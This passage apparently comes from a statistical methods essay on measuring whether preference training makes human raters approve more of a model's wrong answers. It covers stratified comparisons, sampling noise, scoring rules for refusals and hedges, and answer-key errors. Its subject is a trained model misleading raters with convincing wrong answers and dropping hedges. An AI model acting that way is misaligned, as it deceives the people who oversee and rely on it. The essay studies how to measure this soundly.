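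Raters may approve more of the wrong programs written after training because the bugs are smaller, which would be some improvement, or because equally serious bugs are harder to spot. In one of the paper's examples, the program from before training passed none of the official tests and the one from after training passed 26.8%. In another, the share fell from 58.1% to 32.6%. In both cases, the rater caught the earlier program's mistake and missed the later one's. A study could separate the two explanations by comparing wrong programs that pass a similar share of the official tests.

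### Principal stratification

Medical statisticians have a well-developed theory of comparisons like this one, because they face the same problem when patients die during a trial. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented example in which researchers want to know how a drug affects quality of life after two years:

- 20% of patients would survive with or without the drug, and it raises their average score from 700 to 900.
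- 40% would survive only with the drug, with an average score of 600.
- 20% would survive only without it, with an average score of 800.
- 20% would die either way.

The drug raises average quality of life by 200 points among the only patients for whom the comparison makes sense. Among all survivors, however, the average is 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug seems to lower quality of life. This happens because the two groups of survivors are different mixtures of people.

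For rater approval, giving a wrong answer corresponds to surviving, and the rater's verdict on that answer corresponds to quality of life, because a rater can approve a wrong answer only if the model gave one. Comparing the false positive rate over all wrong answers is therefore like comparing all the survivors, and comparing it on both-wrong questions is like comparing only the patients who would survive either way.

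Frangakis and Rubin named this approach principal stratification in 2002. It groups units by what would happen to them under both treatments, rather than by what happened under the one they received. As the lecture slides *Principal Stratification* explain, the treatment cannot move a unit from one group to another, so any comparison of treatments within a group is a causal effect.

In medicine, researchers can't see which group a patient belongs to, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that the method therefore describes an unknown set of people, possibly very few or none, and depends on assumptions that no experiment could test. Much of this objection doesn't apply to language models, because researchers can put the same question to both models and see which group it belongs to. The method's usefulness is still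 in doubt, because a user doesn't know whether both models would get a question wrong, and fewer questions will fall into that group as models improve.

If researchers assign raters at random and hide which model wrote each answer, the running example would support the causal claim that, on questions both models get wrong, replacing the before model's answer with the after model's raises a rater's chance of approving by 15 points. The claim applies to one training run, and another run of the same procedure might give a different figure. The claim also doesn't cover questions that only one model gets wrong, or separate selection from learned persuasion.

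### When luck decides the row

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If researchers collect only one answer to each question from each model, the row of the transition table a question falls into depends partly on chance.

Suppose a model always gets 60 of 200 questions right, always gets 60 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 80. If it answers the set twice with no training in between, about 20 questions will go from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right. The 20 new errors in the running example could therefore be luck, but luck alone would rarely produce the 40 corrections as well.

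*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reduced this problem by asking each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times before and after an update. It counted a question as changed only if the share of correct answers moved by more than measurement error would explain. Correctness rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with answers reliably improving on 306 questions and reliably getting worse on 254. For at least half of these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or more.

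Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word removes the randomness, but single answers are still an unreliable measure of which questions changed. Cacioli compared them with repeated answers for an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Of the 329 questions that seemed to flip when judged by single answers, 83 had not reliably changed. Single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had. They can miss a change because a model that goes from being right nine times in ten to six times in ten can still have the correct answer as its most likely one.

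Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for good reliability across a whole test, partly because there are many questions that these models always get right or always get wrong. Classifying individual questions takes more answers. For a question that a model has an even chance of getting right, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three answers and 16 with ten.

Luck distorts the both-wrong comparison less. If the before model gets a question wrong half the time and the after model gets it wrong 40% of the time, both answers in a single pair will be wrong 20% of the time. On average, the question then has a weight of 0.2 in the false positive rates both before and after training, so the mix of questions still matches. With several answers per question, researchers can estimate the two error rates and use their product as the question's weight instead of relying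 on a single pair. They can check all the answers against the answer key, and raters need to judge only a sample of the wrong ones.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Reducing data noise requires more questions or a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions.

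### Testing a change in correctness

McNemar's test is the standard test for a paired change between two outcomes, such as right and wrong. It uses only the questions whose outcome changed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these changes "fixes" and "breaks" and explains that if the two models were equally good, each changed question would be equally likely to be either. The running example has 40 fixes and 20 breaks. A fair coin tossed 60 times gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 1.3% of the time, so the gain in correctness is probably real.

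The size of the net gain is much less certain. The estimate is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 17.5. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval, which would then run from 0.3 to 19.7 points.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. A standard formula for unpaired samples called for a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. In terms of the transition table, the paired formula is

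N = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

where N is the number of questions needed, D is the share of questions that change between right and wrong, and δ is the net change. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. In the running example, D is 30% and δ is 10%, so N is about 228. A study with 200 questions would be slightly too small by this standard.

### How precisely 100 both-wrong questions can measure false positives

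The same test applies to raters' verdicts. On the 60 both-wrong questions in the example, raters approved only the after-training answer on 15 and only the before-training answer on 6. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this 15-point rise in the false positive rate would not be statistically significant.

Wen and colleagues probably had about 100 both-wrong questions in each experiment. With the example's proportions, that many questions would give a rise of 15 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 26. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 16 points, or 19 if the verdicts on the two answers to a question were unrelated. It could find rises as large as the published ones but could easily miss one half as large. Detecting a 5-point rise would take about 1,100 both-wrong questions if raters again changed their verdict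 on 35% of them.

Even these figures are optimistic, because each rater judges many answers, and answers to questions about the same subject or passage tend to be right or wrong together. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten. That number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similarities within subjects.

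Resampling, also called bootstrapping, can account for such links. Researchers draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which questions the study included. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) uses the same draw of questions for every model, which preserves the pairing. A study that sampled some rows of the transition table more heavily than others, as Wen and colleagues did, should also resample those groups separately.

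Resampling questions does not show how much the result depends on the choice of raters. *LongEval* (2023), a guide to human evaluation of summaries, resamples the annotators instead. A study of preference training needs to do both. One common approach adds the variance from resampling questions to the variance from resampling raters, then subtracts the variance from resampling individual judgements, which the sum counts twice. With only ten raters, as in the programming experiment, the rater variance is a rough estimate, and recruiting more raters may help more than adding questions.

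Raters' approval of newly introduced errors is the hardest to measure, because there are few such errors. In the running example, raters approved 9 of 20, or 45%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 68%. Wen and colleagues' raters judged answers to 50 questions that only one model got right. If correctness stayed flat, about 25 of those would be new errors, and the margin would still be about 20 points either way. However, researchers can use the answer key to find these questions before any rater sees them, include as many as possible, and then weight the results to reflect the questions' true share.

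## Refusals, hedges and partly correct answers

The two-by-two table requires every answer to be right or wrong and every verdict to be yes or no. But models sometimes refuse to answer, hedge their claims or write programs that pass only some of their tests, and raters sometimes can't decide. The rule researchers choose for fitting these cases into the table can create or erase a rise in the false positive rate.

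Suppose that before training a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, refuses 20 and gets 30 wrong. After training it gets 60 right, refuses 2 and gets 38 wrong. Both times, raters approve 80% of the right answers, 40% of the wrong ones and none of the refusals. (This example is invented and separate from the running one. The calculations in this section are new, including those from published figures.)

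| How refusals count | Correctness (p) | True approval rate (t) | False positive rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 50% → 60% | 80% → 80% | 24% → 38% |
| As correct answers | 70% → 62% | 57% → 77% | 40% → 40% |
| Left out | 62.5% → 61.2% | 80% → 80% | 40% → 40% |

Under the first rule, which counts refusals as wrong, the false positive rate rises by 14 points after training, even though the raters behave identically before and after. This happens because refusals are easy to reject, and the wrong answers include 20 of them before training but only 2 afterwards. Under the second rule, correctness seems to fall and raters seem to have become much better at recognising correct answers, but only because they have 2 refusals to reject instead of 20.

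Undetected errors rise from 12 to 15.2 per 100 questions whichever rule the researchers choose, because raters are assumed never to approve a refusal. But raters asked whether a reply is good, rather than whether it is correct, may well approve an honest "I don't know". If raters approved half of the refusals and the study counted refusals as wrong, the false positive rate would fall from 44% to 40.5%.

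Real models differ by about as much as the two in the example. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of its subjects correctly. Llama described 30% incorrectly and declined most of the rest, while Gemma described 58.7% incorrectly and declined very few. If raters approved 40% of each model's wrong answers and none of its refusals, the false positive rate with refusals counted as wrong would be about 20% for Llama and 38% for Gemma.

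Refusals can't explain the results of Wen and colleagues, because their question-answering models had to choose one of two options and their programming models had to write a program. "Unsure" votes and partly working programs could still have affected the results.

### When refusing is correct

A refusal is the correct reply to a question that has no answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions that models should decline because the evidence needed to answer them is missing. Its accuracy measure counts both correct answers and correct refusals as successes. This is reasonable for such a test, but it would be far too generous on ordinary questions, because a model could score 100% by refusing everything.

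Models that are good at declining unanswerable questions often decline answerable ones too. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, reports that models with high refusal rates on those concepts also tend to refuse relatively often when asked about real ones. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions. An answer key should therefore mark in advance which questions are answerable, so that a refusal can count as correct on the unanswerable ones and be counted separately on the rest.

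The wording of a question also affects how often models invent an answer. In *PhantomBench*, models did so 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept existed. The models from before and after preference training should therefore get the same wording and the same instructions about when to refuse.

### From avoidance to wrong answers

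When refusals count as wrong, the false positive rate is the share of actual wrong answers that raters approve, multiplied by the share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers rather than refusals. Only the first share depends on the raters. In the example, it is 40%, while the second share rises from 60% (30 of 50) to 95% (38 of 40).

Zhou and colleagues measured the second figure in 2024, in the same work as their rater study. They sorted about 4.2 million replies from 32 models into correct, incorrect and avoidant, then divided the number of incorrect replies by the total number of incorrect and avoidant ones. They call a high value "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

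Models trained further to follow instructions or satisfy human raters avoided questions much less than raw models did, and gave many more wrong answers. In OpenAI's GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, an early model trained with RLHF. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and had almost vanished by GPT-4. The change was smaller but still clear in Meta's LLaMA family. Avoidance also rose little on harder questions, where it would have been most useful.

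This is good evidence that the kind of shift in the example happens, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The study includes nine pairs of models that differ only in the further training, and six of those pairs are from the BLOOM family, whose further training used a mixture of tasks and no human preferences. Some of the lost avoidance was also not honest caution, because the category includes text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which raw models often produced. After further training, admissions of ignorance replaced some of this text, though not consistently.

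Later tests show that models from different developers can have very different refusal rates. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o declined only 1% of them and got 60.8% wrong, so 98% of its non-correct replies were wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%, and 51% of its non-correct replies were wrong answers.

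*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same ratio for a test that the company Artificial Analysis runs. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of replies that are not fully correct. Partially correct replies count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a model's rate falls when its incorrect replies become partially correct.

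In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the leaderboard for the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate of wrong answers among non-correct replies is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at particular effort settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79% of questions correct, and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 12% of questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. If raters approved 40% of each model's wrong answers and none of its other non-correct replies, a study that counted every non-correct reply as wrong would report a false positive rate of 1.6% for the Gemini models and over 20% for Fable. GPT-5's rate was 81% on the first version of the test in 2025, but the two versions' rates are not directly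 comparable because the questions differ.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Fable's rate is high partly because the denominator, its number of non-correct replies, is so small. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, but if it gets few questions right, it gives nearly 8 wrong answers per 100 questions.

### "Probably X" when X is false

A hedged answer contains a claim and a level of confidence. A grader can check a single claim against the answer key, but needs many answers to judge the confidence. If a model marks 100 claims "probably" and 75 are correct, its hedging was reasonable, even though 25 claims were false.

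Suppose raters approve all 100. If their task was to judge whether each claim was true, they missed 25 errors, and their false positive rate on these answers is 100%. If their task was to judge whether each reply was reasonable, they may have made no mistakes. An approval of "probably X" when X is false should therefore count as an undetected error about the claim, with a separate note that the model gave a warning. Readers who check the answer because of the warning will suffer less harm than those who read a flat assertion.

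SimpleQA's rules mostly grade an answer on what it claims, regardless of hedging. A hedged answer is correct if it contains the right answer and no contradiction, and incorrect if it contradicts the right answer. But a model can turn an error into a non-answer by adding one word. If the true figure is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure.

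Other tests draw the line elsewhere:

- In *AA-Omniscience*, a reply that admits ignorance and then names two possible people, one of them right, counts as not attempted. SimpleQA treats a similar list of guesses as incorrect.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to ignore expressions of uncertainty and to count even a random guess as an attempt.
- *Cortex* (2026) uses SimpleQA's questions with a shorter set of rules, under which an incomplete answer is incorrect. Under the original rules, a reply that gives one of two names and admits not knowing the other is not attempted.

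Whether hedged errors count as wrong answers or as not attempted matters if training changes how often a model hedges, as it may well do. Zhou and colleagues note that developers' further training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. Suppose raters approve 20% of hedged wrong answers and 40% of unhedged ones, and the model hedges half of its wrong answers before training and none after. If hedged errors count as wrong, the false positive rate rises from 30% to 40%. If they count as not attempted, the rate is 40% both before and after. The raters' standards haven't changed, but readers have lost a warning that used to help them, and the second rule hides that loss.

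Collecting the answer and the model's confidence separately is cleaner. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Higher scores went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. A study of preference training could ask the models before and after training for a best guess and a confidence score, show raters the full reply, and report approval of wrong claims at each level of confidence.

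### When the rater is unsure

A rater's "unsure" is a refusal to judge, and it causes the same problem in the table's columns as a model's refusal does in the rows. Wen and colleagues counted it as a rejection. To see how much that could matter, suppose some of the rejections in the running example were really "unsure" votes. Say that of every 100 wrong answers, raters approved 30, rejected 40 and were unsure about 30 before training, and approved 45, rejected 45 and were unsure about 10 after training.

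| How "unsure" counts | False positive rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As rejection | 30% → 45% | +15 points |
| As approval | 60% → 55% | −5 points |
| As half an approval | 45% → 50% | +5 points |
| Left out | 43% → 50% | +7 points |

Raters have become more decisive about both approving and rejecting answers, but the first rule counts only the increase in approvals. That rule is defensible if unsure readers would not use the answer. The second rule better describes readers who would use it anyway, perhaps because they have no alternative.

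The published study doesn't give the number of "unsure" votes in each cell, so nobody can repeat this calculation for its results. It does report that raters became more likely to approve wrong answers with full confidence in question answering, while the extra approvals of wrong answers in programming were mainly at 75% confidence. If the researchers had counted only full confidence as approval, more of the rise would probably have remained in question answering than in programming.

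### Programs that pass some of their tests

Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. That rule suits the raters' task, which was to judge whether the program was correct, but it groups a program that fails one test with one that fails them all.

A strict threshold for correctness can raise the false positive rate when a model's failures become less serious. Suppose that 35 of 100 programs work both before and after training. Before training, 10 others nearly work and 55 fail badly. After training, 40 nearly work and 25 fail badly. Raters approve 60% of the near misses and 20% of the bad failures both times. If only working programs count as correct, correctness stays at 35% while the false positive rate rises from 26% to 45%. If near misses also count as correct, correctness rises from 45% to 75% while the false positive rate stays at 20%.

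These strict figures look similar to the study's programming results, but its printed examples do not fit the explanation. In four pairs of programs, the rater caught the earlier program's fault and missed the later one's. The share of official tests passed went from 58.3% to 26.8% in the first pair, 0% to 26.8% in the second, 34.2% to 44.7% in the third and 58.1% to 32.6% in the fourth. All eight programs counted as wrong, and none of the later ones nearly worked. If passing half the tests were enough, two of the earlier programs would count as correct, but none of the later ones would. However, the researchers chose these pairs to show how raters were misled, so the pairs are weak evidence about the average program.

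Using a graded score, the share of tests a program passed, avoids the need for a threshold. The rejected program that passed 58.3% of its tests adds 0.583 to the correct-rejected total and 0.417 to the wrong-rejected total. The approved program that passed 26.8% adds 0.268 to the correct-approved total and 0.732 to the wrong-approved total. The shares of the four cells still sum to one, and every formula in the decomposition still holds.

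Scores for partly correct answers can be hard to interpret. One problem in the study asks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue, and the program must print "YES" or "NO". A program that always printed "NO" would pass every test whose correct answer is "NO", but it would be useless. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a graded scheme for multiple-choice tests, in which a model keeps guessing until it is right and loses credit for each wrong guess. With four options, success on the second try earns two thirds of the credit. This measures partial knowledge, but someone who acts on the first guess gets no benefit from the second.

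For long answers, researchers and raters can each mark every claim separately. The two-by-two table then applies to claims, and "right" and "wrong" have their ordinary meanings again. The results can look very different from those under a strict threshold. GDP.pdf, a test of how well models answer questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria spread over 100 tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on only 33.2% of tasks. If each task had 13 criteria and success on one were independent of success on the others, the model would have to meet about 92% of the criteria to get that result. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would make the true figure lower.

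Claim-by-claim marking has its own biases. If training makes answers longer by adding obvious truths, the share of correct claims rises even though no errors have been removed. Averaging within each answer first stops long answers from counting more than short ones, but it doesn't correct for the padding. Claim-by-claim marking also gives an error that ruins the conclusion the same weight as a wrong date mentioned in passing. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks, a model earns the percentage of objectives it completes but gets zero for the task if it breaks any of a set of prohibitions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A study of raters could use a similar compromise, counting an answer as wrong if it contains a serious error and grading the other answers claim by claim.

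### Fixing the rules and reporting a range

Researchers should choose all these rules before they see any results. Otherwise they can try several and keep the one that gives the most striking change, perhaps without realising it. The rules should cover the exact question raters will answer, how to treat each kind of unclear answer, with examples, and any threshold for partial success.

Someone also needs to check that graders apply the rules consistently. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the automatic grader on only two. That is reassuring for short answers, but *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the test, reports that automatic grading was inconsistent on some recurring kinds of reply. Some inconsistencies were about whether an answer was correct, and others about whether the model had attempted one.

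Alongside the main result, a study should report the change in the false positive rate under the most and least favourable reasonable rules. The range is 0 to +14 points in the refusal example and −5 to +15 points in the "unsure" example. Counting "unsure" as rejection gives the lowest false positive rate both before and after training but also the largest rise, so the rule with the lowest rate isn't always the most favourable to training.

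These ranges count "unsure" the same way for both models. The range is wider if "unsure" might mean something different for each model. Counting "unsure" as approval before training and rejection afterwards gives a fall of 15 points, and the reverse gives a rise of 25. Blind raters who see both models' answers in mixed order have little reason to use the word differently for each, so the narrower range is usually enough.

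Better still, researchers can publish the counts before applying any rule. With three kinds of answer and three kinds of verdict, the table for each model has nine cells:

| | Raters approve | Raters are unsure | Raters reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | | |
| Refused or unclear | | | |
| Wrong | | | |

Zhou and colleagues, who also used three categories, point out that terms such as "false positive" and "sensitivity" are hard to apply to a table like this. An approved refusal, for instance, is neither a correct approval nor an undetected error in the usual sense. But readers who have the nine counts for both models can merge rows and columns to suit their own use and check whether false positives still rise.

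## Mistakes in the answer key

So far the answer key has counted as the truth, but real keys contain mistakes, and these distort the false positive rate more as models improve. When a key marks a correct answer wrong, raters usually approve the answer anyway, and the study records an undetected error that never happened. A good model gives few wrong answers, so a handful of such cases can make up much of the group on which the false positive rate is calculated. (The calculations in this section are new unless a source is named for them.)

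### How a 3% error rate adds 20 points

Suppose, separately from the running example, that a key mismarks 3% of answers at random, and that raters approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones regardless of the key's mark. If a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 95% right, the key marks as wrong 285 of the 9,500 correct answers and 485 of the 500 wrong ones. Of these 770 answers, 37% are actually correct. Raters approve about 256 of the 285 and 146 of the 485, so the measured false positive rate is 402 out of 770, or 52%, although raters miss only 30% of the real errors.

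The group marked wrong is a mixture. If m is the share of it that is really correct, raters approve that share at the rate t and the rest at the rate f, which gives mt + (1 − m)f. Rearranged, this is

measured f = f + m × (t − f)

If the key errs on a share e of all answers at random, then

m = pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

The numerator is the correct answers that the key marks wrong, and the denominator adds the wrong answers that it marks wrong. As correctness, p, rises, the numerator grows and the added term in the denominator shrinks.

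| True correctness | Share of "wrong" answers that are correct (m) | Measured f | Undetected errors per 100 answers, true and measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 32% | 15.0 and 15.9 |
| 80% | 11% | 37% | 6.0 and 8.0 |
| 90% | 22% | 43% | 3.0 and 5.3 |
| 95% | 37% | 52% | 1.5 and 4.0 |

The raters are the same in every row. When the model is correct 97% of the time, its error rate equals the answer key's, and half of the answers marked wrong are correct. If the model made no errors, the measured false positive rate would be 90%.

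The measured true approval rate, t, rises only from 88% to 90% between the first row and the last. Because f rises while t stays nearly steady, the raters seem to become less discerning. The measured d′ falls from 1.66 to 1.22, although its true value is 1.81 throughout.

Mistakes in the key distort undetected errors per question less. The measured figure exceeds the true one by e × (a − b), which is at most 3 points here, and the measured figure still falls as the model improves. At moderate correctness, the mistakes have little effect on either figure. In the running example, a 3% error rate in the key would change the rise in f from 15 points to 15.5.

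Errors in real answer keys aren't random. If the people who wrote the key share the raters' misconceptions, raters will reject many of the correct answers that the key marks wrong, so f will be inflated less. But the key will also mark as correct some of the mistakes that raters miss.

### Correct answers that keys reject

Mistakes in the answer key already matter for the strongest models. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics and at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. Experts then found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra was right in each of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50, so most of the answers first marked wrong were correct.

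For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six published tests. On four of them, the physicists reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Only 12 were real failures. In 143 cases the question or the reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. If a study dropped the faulty questions but kept the graders, 95 of the remaining 107 answers marked wrong would be correct. Raters who actually approve 30% of wrong answers would then appear to approve 83% of them.

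Programming tests also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a model's fix must pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls the benchmark "flawed" and gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of its samples contain errors. It also explains that correct code can fail, for example because the model renamed a method that the tests use.

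OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests import a function whose name, "get_annotation", isn't in the task description, so many valid fixes fail immediately. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate.

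The share of faulty tasks is still not the e in the formula, because a model can pass a faulty task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

Checking individual answers gives a more useful figure. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random and had a language model judge whether each fix worked. The tests had rejected 24% of correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, raters with a true f of 30% would appear to have an f of 42% when the model is right half the time, and 61% when it is right 80% of the time. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, and its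 judge can also err, so these figures need an independent check.

A key can also be wrong because it covers fewer kinds of error than the raters look for. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted a false claim in source passages, had models answer questions from the altered text, and asked AI judges to flag any factual error against the originals. The automatic label recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim, so if a judge flagged an answer that had not adopted it, the study counted an apparent false positive. A human reviewer examined 25 of these and found no genuine false alarms: 22 answers contained some other real error, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear.

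In that study a "positive" is a flagged error, the reverse of its meaning here. Its false positives are therefore answers that the judges rejected but the label treated as correct. A wrong label in these cases makes the measured t too low and does not inflate f. The study's "false negatives" correspond to undetected errors. The reviewer examined nine and confirmed six as genuine misses, and some of the rest were due to labels that were too broad. One person reviewed a sample designed to explain the disagreements, so these counts do not show how common each fault is.

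### Tests that pass wrong programs

A weak test suite has the opposite fault of marking wrong programs correct. This would not change the measured f if the tests missed wrong programs at random, because the ones they caught would still be typical. But a person would often miss the same bugs that the tests miss.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 650 are wrong, and raters approve 195 of the wrong ones, so f is 30%. The tests pass 100 of the wrong programs, including 70 that raters approved. The study counts 125 approvals among 550 wrong programs and reports an f of 23%. The other 70 undetected errors appear in the table as correct, approved answers. If preference training makes such programs more common, correctness will seem to rise.

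*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports an audit of APPS, the set of programming problems that Wen and colleagues used. The researchers picked 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved, checked one program for each by hand, and found that 60% of the programs were wrong. The model had 10,000 tries at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests, so the rate would probably be much lower in a study that takes one program per problem. On the researchers' own set of problems, adding machine-generated tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the rate from 62% to 4%.

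Tests written for real software can be weak too. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) examined Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real projects. For 59 bugs (9% of those the researchers could use), deleting a single statement made all the tests pass, although that was very likely not a correct fix.

### The keys behind the 2024 study

Wen and colleagues' question-answering key came from QuALITY. Its creators, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), tested the key by having three new people answer each of 367 questions. The majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of the disagreements must be the new readers' mistakes, so the key's error rate is probably below 6.5%. The key also differs from the question writer's intended answer on about 4% of questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024)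 kept only questions where the two matched, which is an easy way to remove doubtful items.

Even an error rate of 6.5% in the answer key could not have produced the reported rise in false positives. Correctness stayed near half, so the share of correct answers among those marked wrong probably changed little. When a two-option question was marked wrong both before and after training, the answer was the same both times. If 6.5% of those marks were mistaken and raters' approval of correct answers did not change, the true rise with the task-specific reward would be about 25.8 points, not the reported 24.1.

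In the programming experiment, the answer key included the two easy tests that decided the reward. On a problem with few other tests, a program that earned the reward was already close to being marked correct. Weak tests would therefore probably have favoured the after model and hidden some of its undetected errors, so they are more likely to have made the reported rise in such errors too small than too large.

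### Re-checking all four cells

A researcher who knows the key's error rate can correct for it. When the errors are random,

b = (measured b − eA) / (1 − 2e)

In the example with 95% correctness, measured b is 4.02% and A is 87%, and correcting with an e of 3% recovers the true b of 1.5%. But the result is very sensitive to e. The true false positive rate is 30%, but correcting both b and correctness would give 40% with an e of 2% and 15% with an e of 4%. Estimating e that precisely requires checking a lot of answers.

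Re-checking only the answers on which raters and the key disagree biases the result in the raters' favour, because each correction turns an apparent rater error into a success and none does the reverse. Answers that the raters and the key both get wrong are never re-checked. In the weak-test example, re-checking the disagreements would uncover the 30 wrong programs that passed the tests but that raters rejected. Moving them into the wrong group lowers the measured f from 23% to 22%, even further from the true 30%. The 70 undetected errors that also passed the tests would still be counted as correct.

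In the example with a 3% error rate, the same procedure gives 29% when the model is right half the time and 28% when it is right 95% of the time. That is far better than the uncorrected 52%, but raters who have not changed now seem to have improved slightly.

Ansari and colleagues started from model failures on the four tests described above, so they could find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not wrong answers that had been marked correct. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) mostly covers successes instead. Software maintainers reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests and only 31 that had failed. They found valid patches wrongly rejected on 1 of 27 issues, but with so few issues the true share could be as high as 19%.

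A sounder design draws a random sample from each of the four cells, for the models before and after preference training. The people re-checking the answers should not know the key's mark, the rater's verdict or which model wrote the answer. They should preferably solve the question before reading the answer, since a persuasive argument could mislead them just as it misled the raters. OpenAI took a similar precaution with SWE-Bench Pro, where engineers formed their own view of each task before using the automated analysis, but they reviewed only the 286 tasks a filter had flagged.

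The results then need weighting by the size of each cell, which can change them substantially. The audit in *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of memory in conversational AI, deliberately over-sampled suspect items, and reviewers judged the key correct on only 69% of the sample. After weighting to match the released questions, the figure was about 97.8%.

An answer key may contain mistakes even if a sample of it shows none. By a common rule of thumb, if none of n sampled cases is faulty, the true rate is probably below 3/n. *RealCompanion* (2026) reports a check of 119 items that an automated auditor had not flagged. None had a faulty reference answer, so the rate among such items is probably below about 2.5%.

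The cell of approved answers that the key marks correct needs the largest sample. In the example with 95% correctness, this cell holds about 8,300 of the 10,000 answers. Even if a re-check of 300 of them found no errors, up to 1% of the cell, or 83 answers, could still be undetected errors, and the true total across all cells is only 150. The 770 answers that the key marks wrong are few enough to re-check in full.

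Re-checkers also make mistakes. In METR's study, maintainers who did not know where each patch came from accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Many of their objections to AI-written patches were about code quality, which a key for correctness should ignore. Having two people independently re-check some of the same answers would show how much of the apparent key error is disagreement between re-checkers.

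## Weighing correct answers gained against undetected errors added

In the running example, preference training adds 14 correct-approved answers and 3 undetected errors to every 100 questions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an undetected error costs the person who believes it, which no answer key can supply. (The calculations in this section are new unless the text names a source for them.)

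### The break-even cost

Let a correct-approved answer be worth 1 and let an undetected error cost k. Rejected answers are worth nothing, on the assumption that a reader who rejects an answer is back where they started. The net change from training is then

net change = Δa − kΔb

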